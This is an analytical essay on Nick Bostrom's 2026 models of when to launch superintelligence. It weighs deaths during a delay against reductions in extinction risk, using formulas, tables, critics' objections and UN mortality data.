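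Bostrom replied that he does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible and complex ethics, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility. Philosophers ordinarily work out what a single theory implies, and he had already spent years on the implications of the impersonal view. In a note at the start of his 2026 paper, Bostrom cautions that anyone judging which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors.

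Häggström calls this kind of caveat a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the case for speed now and leaving the other analysis for a future that may never come. This is a fair complaint about the paper's likely influence, but it isn't an objection to the calculation.

Häggström's other complaint does affect the calculation. He is alive now and cares about future generations, yet the paper gives that concern no weight. Bostrom suggests that affection among the living roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want to hurry for the sake of the old. But no opposing wish offsets the wish that humanity continue after one's own death. Counting that wish would be consistent with a person-affecting view, since it belongs to people who already exist. Extinction would then be worse for them than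 the loss of their own years alone.

### A small weight on future lives

If the person-affecting view is only one component of ethics, we also need to decide how much the other components count. One way to combine them is to give every living person a weight of 1 and every possible future person a much smaller weight.

Take a one-year delay that costs 62 million lives and cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is well short of the 0.78 points that would justify it for the sake of the living alone. The cut saves eight million living people in expectation, which leaves a net cost of 54 million. Now suppose that 10²³ future lives are at stake, the number of biological humans that Bostrom thinks the supercluster could hold at any one time. A cut of 0.1 points saves 10²⁰ of them in expectation. The delay breaks even when each future life has a weight of

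54 million/10²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³

or about one two-trillionth of a living person's. The delay also postpones the settlement of space. If that costs a billionth of the future, it loses 10¹⁴ future lives, but at this weight they count for only about 50 of the living.

On the pure total view, the size of the future population makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk. On a mixed view it matters a lot, because the 54 million deaths stay the same however many people come later. If humanity never leaves Earth and 10¹⁶ people are still to come, the delay is justified if each future person gets a weight of at least about five in a million. If only 25 billion more people will ever live, which is in the middle of the projection that Thorstad cites, the cut in risk saves 25 million of them in expectation. That is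 fewer than the 54 million deaths, so the delay isn't justified even if every future person gets full weight.

Some people reject sums of this kind whatever the result. Someone who says that future people hardly matter has probably not worked out whether "hardly" means one part in a trillion or one part in a quadrillion, yet the policy would depend on which it is. The sums also have no natural limit. At a weight of one in a million, the same cut in risk would be worth 10¹⁴ living people, far more than there are. Thomas notes that under total utilitarianism, a one-in-a-billion chance of replacing extinction with a future of 10²⁰ people would justify destroying the well-being of everyone alive ten times over. Giving future lives a small weight only raises the number of future people, or the probability, needed to reach this result.

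Häggström is uneasy about such reasoning in either direction. In his 2016 book, he warned that politicians should not take literally Bostrom's earlier claim that tiny reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable, and he now applies the same warning to Bostrom's case for speed. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2020) finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the utilitarian case for longtermism depends very heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In the example, the chance that 10²³ people ever live might be minuscule, though the 0.1-point cut is not.

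A moral parliament need not multiply a theory's stakes by your confidence in it. If each theory has a fixed number of votes, one in which you have little confidence can't dominate the decision merely because its stakes are huge. Its delegates would have to bargain with those who represent the living. Safety research that doesn't postpone the benefits of AI should pass easily, because on Lewis's estimate the living gain from it too. A delay that causes a net loss of 54 million lives would be much harder to agree on, and delegates for hard versions of the Asymmetry would oppose it outright.

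It may be easier to weigh humanity's future as a whole than to assign a weight to each person in it. If the year's delay cuts the risk by 0.1 points, it breaks even when losing the future, apart from the deaths of everyone now alive, would be about seven times as bad as those deaths. A 0.5-point cut would save 40 million living people in expectation, so the future would need to matter only about half as much as the present population for the delay to break even.

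## Mathematical models of the best launch date for people alive today

Bostrom published his models of the best launch date in February 2026. They give no weight to future generations, and in the simplest ones the best date is the one that gives people alive today the most expected years of remaining life. He advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, since he built the models to show how the best date changes with different assumptions. Readers can work through the simpler models on a pocket calculator, so they can easily find out which assumptions matter most.

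### Launching now or never

The first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

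A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left in place of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%. Better lives raise the limit as well as longer ones. If each year after the launch were worth two present years, the limits would be 98.6% and 67%.

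When a reader took the first result to mean that a 97% risk of extinction was acceptable, Bostrom replied that this could be a highly misleading way to put it. The result shows only that launching would increase life expectancy on the stated assumptions. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years, or whether a thousandth year is worth as much as a fiftieth. His own paper makes the misreading easy, though, because its table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". The comparison also omits launching later, the most realistic alternative to launching now.

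### When to stop waiting

In the second model, safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining launch risk each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. Bostrom finds that the best time to launch, in years from now, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols are:

- p0, the launch risk today
- m0, the mortality hazard before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5% a year
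- m1, the mortality hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year
- r, the rate of safety progress in continuous form. If safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now.

The formula comes from comparing what a little more waiting gains and loses. Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. While people wait, they die at the rate m0, and each person who dies loses a 1 − p chance of another 1,400 years. Safety work meanwhile raises the survivors' chance of getting those years at the rate r × p. The survivors also enjoy some more ordinary life before the launch, a small gain that accounts for the m1 in the numerator below. Gains and losses balance when

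p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

and the rest of the formula counts the years that safety work needs to bring the risk down to this level.

If progress cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, waiting should stop when the risk reaches 18.6%. An initial risk of 5% is already below that, so the best delay is zero. An initial risk of 20% takes about eight months to fall to 18.6%, and an initial risk of 50% takes a little over nine years.

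This has almost the same form as b/(k + b), the stopping point for someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of a good future, but with the mortality hazard in place of the background risk. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and the same rate of safety progress, that person would wait until the launch risk fell to about 1%. People who care only about their own survival would launch at nearly 19%, because each has a 2.5% chance per year of dying before the benefits arrive.

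| Safety progress per year | Waiting stops at a risk of | Best wait from 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best launch date is early when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the launch risk is 50% and safety work removes 2% of it each year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so the best date is today. If safety work removes 90% each year, the risk falls to about 1% within two years, and waiting longer would reduce it little. The best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes roughly 7.5% of the risk each year. However, if safety work makes no progress and the risk is above 97%, the best choice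 is never to launch.

Some readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one argued that a million or a billion years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but denied that a larger one would have this effect in his fuller models. A larger number doesn't have this effect in the simple model either. With a billion years instead of 1,400, the best wait starting from a 50% risk falls by only about three months, to 9.1 years. A larger number increases the loss from dying before the launch and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion.

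A smaller benefit makes much more difference. If the technology raises people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait at 10% progress rises from eight months to nearly 11 years for a 20% risk, and from 9.4 years to 19.5 for a 50% risk. The case for an early launch therefore depends on AI slowing or reversing ageing, not merely curing a few more diseases.

### The break-even for a year's delay

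The same model gives a break-even risk reduction for people alive today. Suppose the launch risk is 10%. Launching now gives each person 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 expected years. If the launch is a year away, the average person lives 0.99 years in the meantime, and 97.5% of people survive to see it. The two dates are equally good when

0.99 + 0.975 × (1 − p1) × 1,400 = 1,260

where p1 is the launch risk a year from now. The solution is about 7.8%, so a year's delay must cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points. On the total view, with a billion years of starlight ahead, the same delay needs to cut it by about one in a billion. The first figure is some 22 million times the second. If a year's pause would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, someone who holds the total view should support it with enthusiasm, while someone who counts only life-years of the living should oppose it.

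The break-even figure falls as the starting risk rises, as it did for the invented patients, to about two percentage points at a launch risk of 20% and 1.2 at 50%. Below a launch risk of about 2.4%, even if waiting a year made the launch perfectly safe, that would not make up for the deaths in the meantime. With 60 years in place of 1,400, the break-even figure at a 10% risk is only 0.6 points.

The 2.2 points are also well above the maximum of 0.78 implied by actual annual deaths. Under a constant hazard with an average remaining life of 40 years, 2.5% of people die in the first year, but most people are too young to be in that much danger. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

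### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds three features of people's preferences, one after another. The table shows how each changes the best time to wait before launch when safety work removes 10% of the risk a year.

| Model | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
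| And life after the launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| And moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The discount rate here applies to people's own later years. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting reduces the value of the longer life far more than that of the life a failed launch would take away, so people should be more cautious. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting affects timing most when safety work is slow. With a 50% risk and progress of 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

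Making life after the launch twice as good brings the best date forward again, but this effect has a limit. Even if that life were infinitely good, a 50% launch risk would still justify waiting about three and a half years, because nobody enjoys the better life if the launch fails.

Discounting can also shorten the wait when the new life is much better than the old one, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If the new life is ten times as good, a 3% discount rate cuts the wait from 9.1 years to 4.1. If the two are equally good, the same rate lengthens the wait.

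The third feature is caution about gambling with one's life. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Someone who refuses that bet values additional years less as they accumulate. Bostrom models this by raising total life-years, adjusted for discounting and quality, to a power below one. Estimates in health economics put the power between 0.65 and 0.85, and his middle setting is 0.74.

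This caution is fairly mild. Without discounting, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and a doubled lifespan, but would accept one between immediate death and a lifespan two and a half times as long. Someone with 40 years left would therefore accept even odds of dying immediately or living about 100 more years. Many people would surely refuse that gamble, and no study of present-day patients can show how people would value their thousandth year.

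Even with all three features included, the launch remains dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it a year, the best time to launch comes when the risk is still 20.6%. The risk at launch is low only if progress is much faster, falling to about 4% when safety work removes 50% a year.

### A pause once the system exists

In the model so far, safety progresses at a constant rate, but the actual rate may well depend on what researchers have to work with. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once such a system exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

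In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25% for a year, at 5% for five years, and at 2% from then on. The first two stages last 1.3 years and together remove nearly half the risk. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If it is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years, which is when the third stage ends.

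These pauses are short because progress on safety slows down, not because the system has become safe. With a starting risk of 50%, launching after the best pause of 1.3 years still has about a 26% chance of killing everyone. If safety work in the third stage removed 10% of the risk a year instead of 5%, the best pause for the same starting risk would be 4.1 years.

The burst of progress also creates a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose developers would normally need another five years, during which safety work removes 5% of the risk a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch would come 3.7 years sooner than it could at the present pace of development, but at a risk of about 26% instead of about 20%. If the risk starts at 80%, the slower route is better.

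Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the stages, whose lengths and rates he chose for illustration. If researchers could learn nearly as much from weaker systems, or if the first capable system were too dangerous to study, there would be much less to gain from hurrying to build it.

Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than any date fixed in advance. In another version of the model, the system's initial risk is unknown, with seven equally likely levels from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers run an imperfect test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and they launch once the results are good enough.

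In the scenario described above, testing postpones the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. A system with a true risk of 1% would launch after 1.4 years on average, and one with a true risk of 99% after 8.9 years. With faster progress in the third stage, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk, because good results end many unnecessary waits. Testing raises expected value by at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

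### If fewer people die during the wait

Delaying the launch harms people alive today because some of them die while waiting, so other ways of keeping them alive reduce that harm. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would reduce age-related decline by 90%. People might then prefer to launch in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. They would face five years at present death rates and 45 years at about a tenth of those rates, which is equivalent to less than ten years at present rates.

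In the first staged scenario, mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 per year as soon as the system exists. The best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 for an initial risk of 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 for an initial risk of 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the two pauses are about 15 and 34 years. If mortality doubles instead, perhaps because AI systems just short of superintelligence help people make biological weapons, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% falls to 2.6 years.

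One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates in the paper how likely such a treatment is, although he acknowledges that one would change the answer considerably. This is a fair criticism, since the main results assume that people's chance of dying stays the same while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom replied that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to have any pause as late as possible. But this possibility also weakens the case for launching, because people who can get longer lives from weaker AI have less to gain from a dangerous system.

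### The old, the sick and the poor

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but this varies widely, and the timing formula gives very different best launch dates for different life expectancies. The figures in the table are based on a successful launch giving everyone 1,400 years and safety work removing 10% of the risk each year.

| Years left without AI | Waiting stops at a risk of | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Cut in a 10% risk that justifies a year's delay |
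|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months | 9.4 points |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.2 points |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years | 1.4 points |

Someone with ten years to live, whether because of old age or illness, would reject a one-year delay unless it made the launch almost perfectly safe, while a healthy young adult would accept it for a much smaller improvement in safety.

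Poor people have two reasons to prefer an earlier launch date. If their lives are hard now, a failed launch takes less from them and a successful one could improve their lives more. They also tend to die sooner. Bostrom finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. He concludes that the best date is earlier for prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

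That argument assumes the poor would receive the treatments. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get them. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and almost no launch risk would be worth taking. A less extreme version is plausible, because new medicines usually reach poor countries late. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive, many of the people with the most reason to want an early launch would die before they benefited.

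A prioritarian also has to decide whether old people, who have few years left but have already had many, are badly off. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. The total length of each life could matter instead, and on that measure the two are equal. He reckons that in rich countries, people who are now about 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Prioritarians who use this measure would therefore give extra weight to a group that wants an early launch.

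The "full cup" view leads to a later launch date. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, like pouring water into a full cup. The 1,400 years therefore lose most of their value. Old people have little left to gain or lose, while the young have the strongest claim to protection because they might die in a failed launch before reaching that age. For a 30-year-old who holds this view strictly, a launch that made life longer but no better would justify hardly any risk. If it also made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would be about 50%, far below 97%.

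Bostrom thinks the view mistakes the usual conditions of old age for an effect of age itself. Illness, loneliness and the loss of friends make late years less attractive now, but the technology he imagines would restore people to youthful health along with their friends and families. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value staying alive even in poor health, but the models require something close to a 900th year being worth as much as a 30th, which the study doesn't show.

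### Jones on growth, mortality and extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about longevity before Bostrom's paper appeared. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks how much extinction risk society should accept for faster economic growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

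In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, an average American should not use the AI at all.

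When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption, so for them even the AI with a 2% yearly risk is worth using for a while. This supports Bostrom's view that the poor would rationally accept more danger, and it doesn't assume that they die younger.

In the second model, launching AI carries a one-time risk of extinction but may also reduce mortality. Without AI, people die at a rate of 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

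| γ | AI brings faster growth only | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, being richer adds little to a life that is already comfortable, so it does not justify much danger. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% only to 7.1%. Longer life can justify more because lower mortality and extinction risk both change the chance of being alive, which Jones describes as being "in the same units". His discount rate, after allowing for births, is 1% a year. Adding mortality of 1% makes the future worth 50 years of present well-being, while adding 0.5% makes it worth about 67. People could therefore accept a 25% risk for longer life alone, which explains most of the figures in the last column.

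These limits are much lower than 97% because lifespans only double and Jones discounts later years. But in both the economists' and the philosophers' models, the case for accepting a serious risk of extinction is weak without a large fall in mortality.

Jones counts people born later as well as those alive today, which leads to a surprising result when he discounts the future less. If AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2, discounting less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI leaves mortality unchanged, as expected when more of the future is at stake. But when AI halves mortality, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With a constant birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster indefinitely, and a planner who hardly discounts the future will take very large risks for that growth.

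This is consistent with the total view's case for patience, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Never using it would lose the larger population forever, while a ten-year delay would lose only ten years' worth. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk, and that his limits apply only after that. He also notes that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

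In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that a programming error had affected the original table of best pauses, and that the best pause is longer than zero for some settings.

### What life-years leave out

Jan Kulveit, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, objects to judging a launch only by the length and quality of people's lives. Parents also want their children to be happy, many people want the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. He says that in the comparison with surgery, a planner decides when to operate without asking what the patient wants.

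Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He thinks AI might help people understand the world, which is already full of devices that most people can't explain. As for the wish that the world should not end, he would consider it in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has not yet written.

Häggström suspects that most people would be baffled if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. An advocate of the models could say that people are confused about their own interests and would agree after reflection. Häggström calls this paternalism and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before any launch.

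Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the launch risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest another 1,400 years would then be as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the second, because the survivors could rebuild. The reader concluded that the second launch must be even worse.

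Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even when the expected results are the same. He also said that the first deal would give some people enormously long lives and others none, which egalitarians would count against it. These are reasons someone might object more strongly to the first deal than to the second, but they don't make the second attractive.

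The models also assume that death is the worst that can happen. Several readers worried about a future in which AI, or a few people who control it, keep everyone else in permanent misery. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest tolerable chance of failure, in a choice between launching now and never launching, would fall from 97% to just under 49%. Bostrom also mentions that AI with the wrong goals might leave many people alive. The highest tolerable chance of launching such a system could then be above 97%, and he thinks it could plausibly be 100%.

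One reader also argued that the launch would never happen. If the best delay under the model is three years today, it will be another three years next year, because the model always counts whoever is alive at the time. This would be true if safety work made no progress during the wait, but then there would be no reason under the model to wait three years at all. When the risk is falling steadily, each year of waiting brings it a year closer to the level at which waiting should stop, so the planned date stays the same.

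A more damaging problem is that the best date is often only slightly better than the alternatives. With a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching now gives people 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting the recommended eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years reduces the expected total to about 1,094, a loss of only 2.4%, but lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to about 12%.

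Another reader rebuilt the model, found a misprint in one of Bostrom's tables, and asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In this example, the launch could then wait 11 years. The risk would have fallen to about 6% by then, and people would still expect to live about another 1,000 years. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in the table.

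## Data and forecasts on what a year of delay costs and buys

The best launch dates in Bostrom's models depend mainly on how fast people die while they wait and how fast safety work lowers the launch risk. Demographers count deaths fairly well, but nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and every figure for it relies on judgement.

### How many people die in a year

Most figures for world deaths come from the United Nations, which last published a full set in 2024. It estimates that 61.7 million people died in 2023, and its figures for later years are projections. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives the UN's projection for 2026 as 63.6 million deaths, or about 174,000 a day. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day matches the projection for 2024, which is about 62.4 million deaths. In both 2024 and 2026, that is roughly 0.77% of the world's population. Ritchie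 and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect the yearly number to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages.

Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die during it. The UN projects about 696 million deaths from 2027 to 2036, and the total doesn't reach a billion until the fourteenth year. Almost five million children under five die each year, so up to 50 million of those deaths would be of young children born after the delay began. The other 650 million or so would be of people alive at the start.

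His conclusion still holds after the correction if only living people count. Suppose that launching without delay would have prevented all of these deaths, and that the launch was otherwise almost certain to succeed. A ten-year delay would then have to cut extinction risk by about eight percentage points to save as many people as it loses. If a billion people died during the delay, it would have to cut the risk by twelve points.

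### Bostrom's formula with real death rates

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year gives people a realistic average of 40 more years, but it is more than three times the real rate. The table shows how his results change with other death rates. Only the first row follows his assumptions, and the other two are new calculations. All three rows assume his 1,400 years of life after a successful launch and safety work that removes 10% of the launch risk each year.

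| Yearly death rate during the wait | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Break-even for one year, 10% risk | Break-even for one year, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.21 points | 1.95 points |
| 0.77%, constant | 11 years | 20 years | 0.62 points | 0.54 points |
| 0.77% now, rising as people age | 8 years | 15 years | 0.63 points | 0.56 points |

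The second row can't be right for long waits. If only 0.77% of today's population died every year, people would live another 130 years on average. The world's death rate is low because so many people are young, and Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) notes that the figure isn't adjusted for age. Europe has 11.4 deaths a year per 1,000 people and Africa has 7.5, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French demographic institute. Europeans live about 15 years longer, but more than a fifth of them are 65 or over, compared with under 4% of Africans.

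The third row allows for the ageing of people alive today. It starts from the present death rate and raises it by about 3.7% a year, so that they live another 40 years on average, as Bostrom assumes. This curve is rough, and a proper calculation would follow each age group separately. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait on this curve is about eight years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 8%. With Bostrom's death rate, it would be best to launch while the risk was still nearly 19%.

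People age little in a year, so ageing hardly affects the break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay. If the launch risk is 10%, the delay must cut it by about 0.6 percentage points, instead of 2.2, to be worthwhile for people now alive. The 0.6-point reduction is still about six million times the break-even on the total view. If the launch risk is already below about 0.7%, even a one-year delay that eliminated it would not make up for the deaths during that year.

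### How soon AI would lower the death rate

These results assume that death rates drop on the day of the launch. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected a slower change in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He thought lifespans might double to about 150 as a result, since life expectancy had nearly doubled in the 20th century.

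The recent trend is slower than that. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years, 8.4 years higher than in 1995. A century of progress at this pace would add about 29 years. The UN expects a further gain of only about four years by 2054, and a century at that pace would add about 14. Compressing a century of ordinary medical progress into a decade would therefore be wonderful, but the gain would be much closer to the case in which AI adds 20 years to people's lives than to the case in which it adds over a thousand. To add over a thousand years, AI would have to reverse ageing, which past progress has not done at all.

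New treatments also take time to reach people. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach enough people to matter worldwide. A superintelligence might design better trials, but researchers testing a treatment for ageing would still have to watch patients for years to learn whether they lived longer, unless regulators accepted earlier signs of benefit.

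Medical progress can also be held up by other industries. Barnett says that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the machines depended on industries such as large-scale liquid helium production. He therefore argues that medicine needs general-purpose AI that can speed up the whole economy, and that specialised medical tools won't be enough. But building the supporting industries would also take time after a launch.

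Access is a problem even for treatments that already exist. The UN says that spending more on cheap measures such as vaccinations, skilled birth attendants and nutritional supplements would save millions of lives over the next decade.

A lag between the launch of AI and its medical benefits usually doesn't reduce the number of deaths added by delaying the launch, because a year's delay still postpones the treatments by a year. The added deaths happen later, when more people are dying each year. If treatments arrive ten years after the launch, a ten-year delay starting in 2027 adds the deaths of 2037 to 2046, which the UN projects at about 818 million. With a 20-year lag, the total is about 935 million, so Barnett's "nearly a billion" would be accurate in that case. Some of those people have not been born yet, so a count limited to people now alive would exclude them.

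In Bostrom's original model, a ten-year lag lengthens the best wait only from eight months to nine. With an ageing population, the lag has a larger effect and makes the best launch date earlier. The next table uses the rising death rate, a 20% launch risk and safety progress of 10% a year.

| What a successful launch brings | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, at once | 8.3 years |
| The same, after a lag of 10 years | 5.8 years |
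| The same, after a lag of 30 years | 1.2 years |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no gain | 9.9 years |
| 20 extra years for certain | 15 years |

Under this curve, three decades from now about 2.3% of the people alive today who are still living would die each year. Bostrom's 2.5% is therefore much too high for a cure ready on launch day, but about right for one that takes 30 years to reach people.

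A lag between the launch and the cures also changes who has a reason to want an early launch. Someone with five years to live gains nothing from a treatment that arrives ten years after the launch, and loses those five years if the launch fails. The very old and very sick have the strongest reason to want an early launch if cures come immediately, but may have none if cures come slowly. The people who gain most from an early launch are then those who would otherwise die just after its treatments became available.

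Cutting a year from the lag for trials and manufacturing would save about as many lives as launching a year earlier. This would not increase launch risk if it took no time away from safety work.

Doubt about whether AI can reverse ageing has little effect on the best wait in these models. With only a 10% chance of success, it rises from 8.3 years to 9.9, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still far more than most people have left. A guaranteed gain of only 20 years justifies a much longer wait. These results assume that every year of life counts equally, and a more cautious person would wait longer in the uncertain case.

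One of Barnett's readers suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the general models that cause most of the worry. If that worked, fewer people would die because of a pause. Barnett doubts it, because he expects general-purpose agents to do much more for health, and he thinks their usefulness and their danger have the same source. Both positions are forecasts, and a fair test would compare how much specialised and general systems reduce deaths. Those data don't exist yet for systems as capable as the ones in dispute.

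### How much a year of safety work achieves

Nobody knows the rate of safety progress, but we can calculate the minimum rate that would justify a delay. At the real death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it removes at least 13% of a 5% launch risk, 6% of a 10% risk, or 3% of a 20% risk. If the risk is 50%, removing less than 1% of it is enough. With Bostrom's death rate, the thresholds for 10% and 20% risks would be about 22% and 10%.

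In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies how a regulator could limit both danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan says nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of this research removes. Amodei thinks researchers get much more safety work done with the latest models than they could a few years earlier. Gan finds this encouraging but points out that it gives a regulator no figure to use.

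Gan bases some of the model's numbers on judgements in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The judgements concern a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. In the forecasters' worked example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to about 40% if independent assessors had to estimate each company's risk and the government capped it.

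Gan turns these two percentages into a rate of progress. The model adds each month's danger into a total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability means a hazard of 1.386, and a 40% probability means 0.511. Gan then treats the safer policy as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual pace. The existing AI adds 0.018 to the hazard during the pause, so the year's research has to cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Each month of research must therefore cut all later hazard by 8.3%, which compounds to 64% in a year.

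If that rate is anywhere near right, waiting a year is an easy decision, even for people who count only the living. The risk falls by 35 percentage points, while at a starting risk of 75% a fall of about a tenth of a point is enough to break even. But Gan's figure is the forecasters' judgement in another form, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgement. It also depends on Gan's assumption that a system of outside assessors can be treated as a one-year pause. And Gan models a permanent loss of human control, which some people might survive, rather than extinction.

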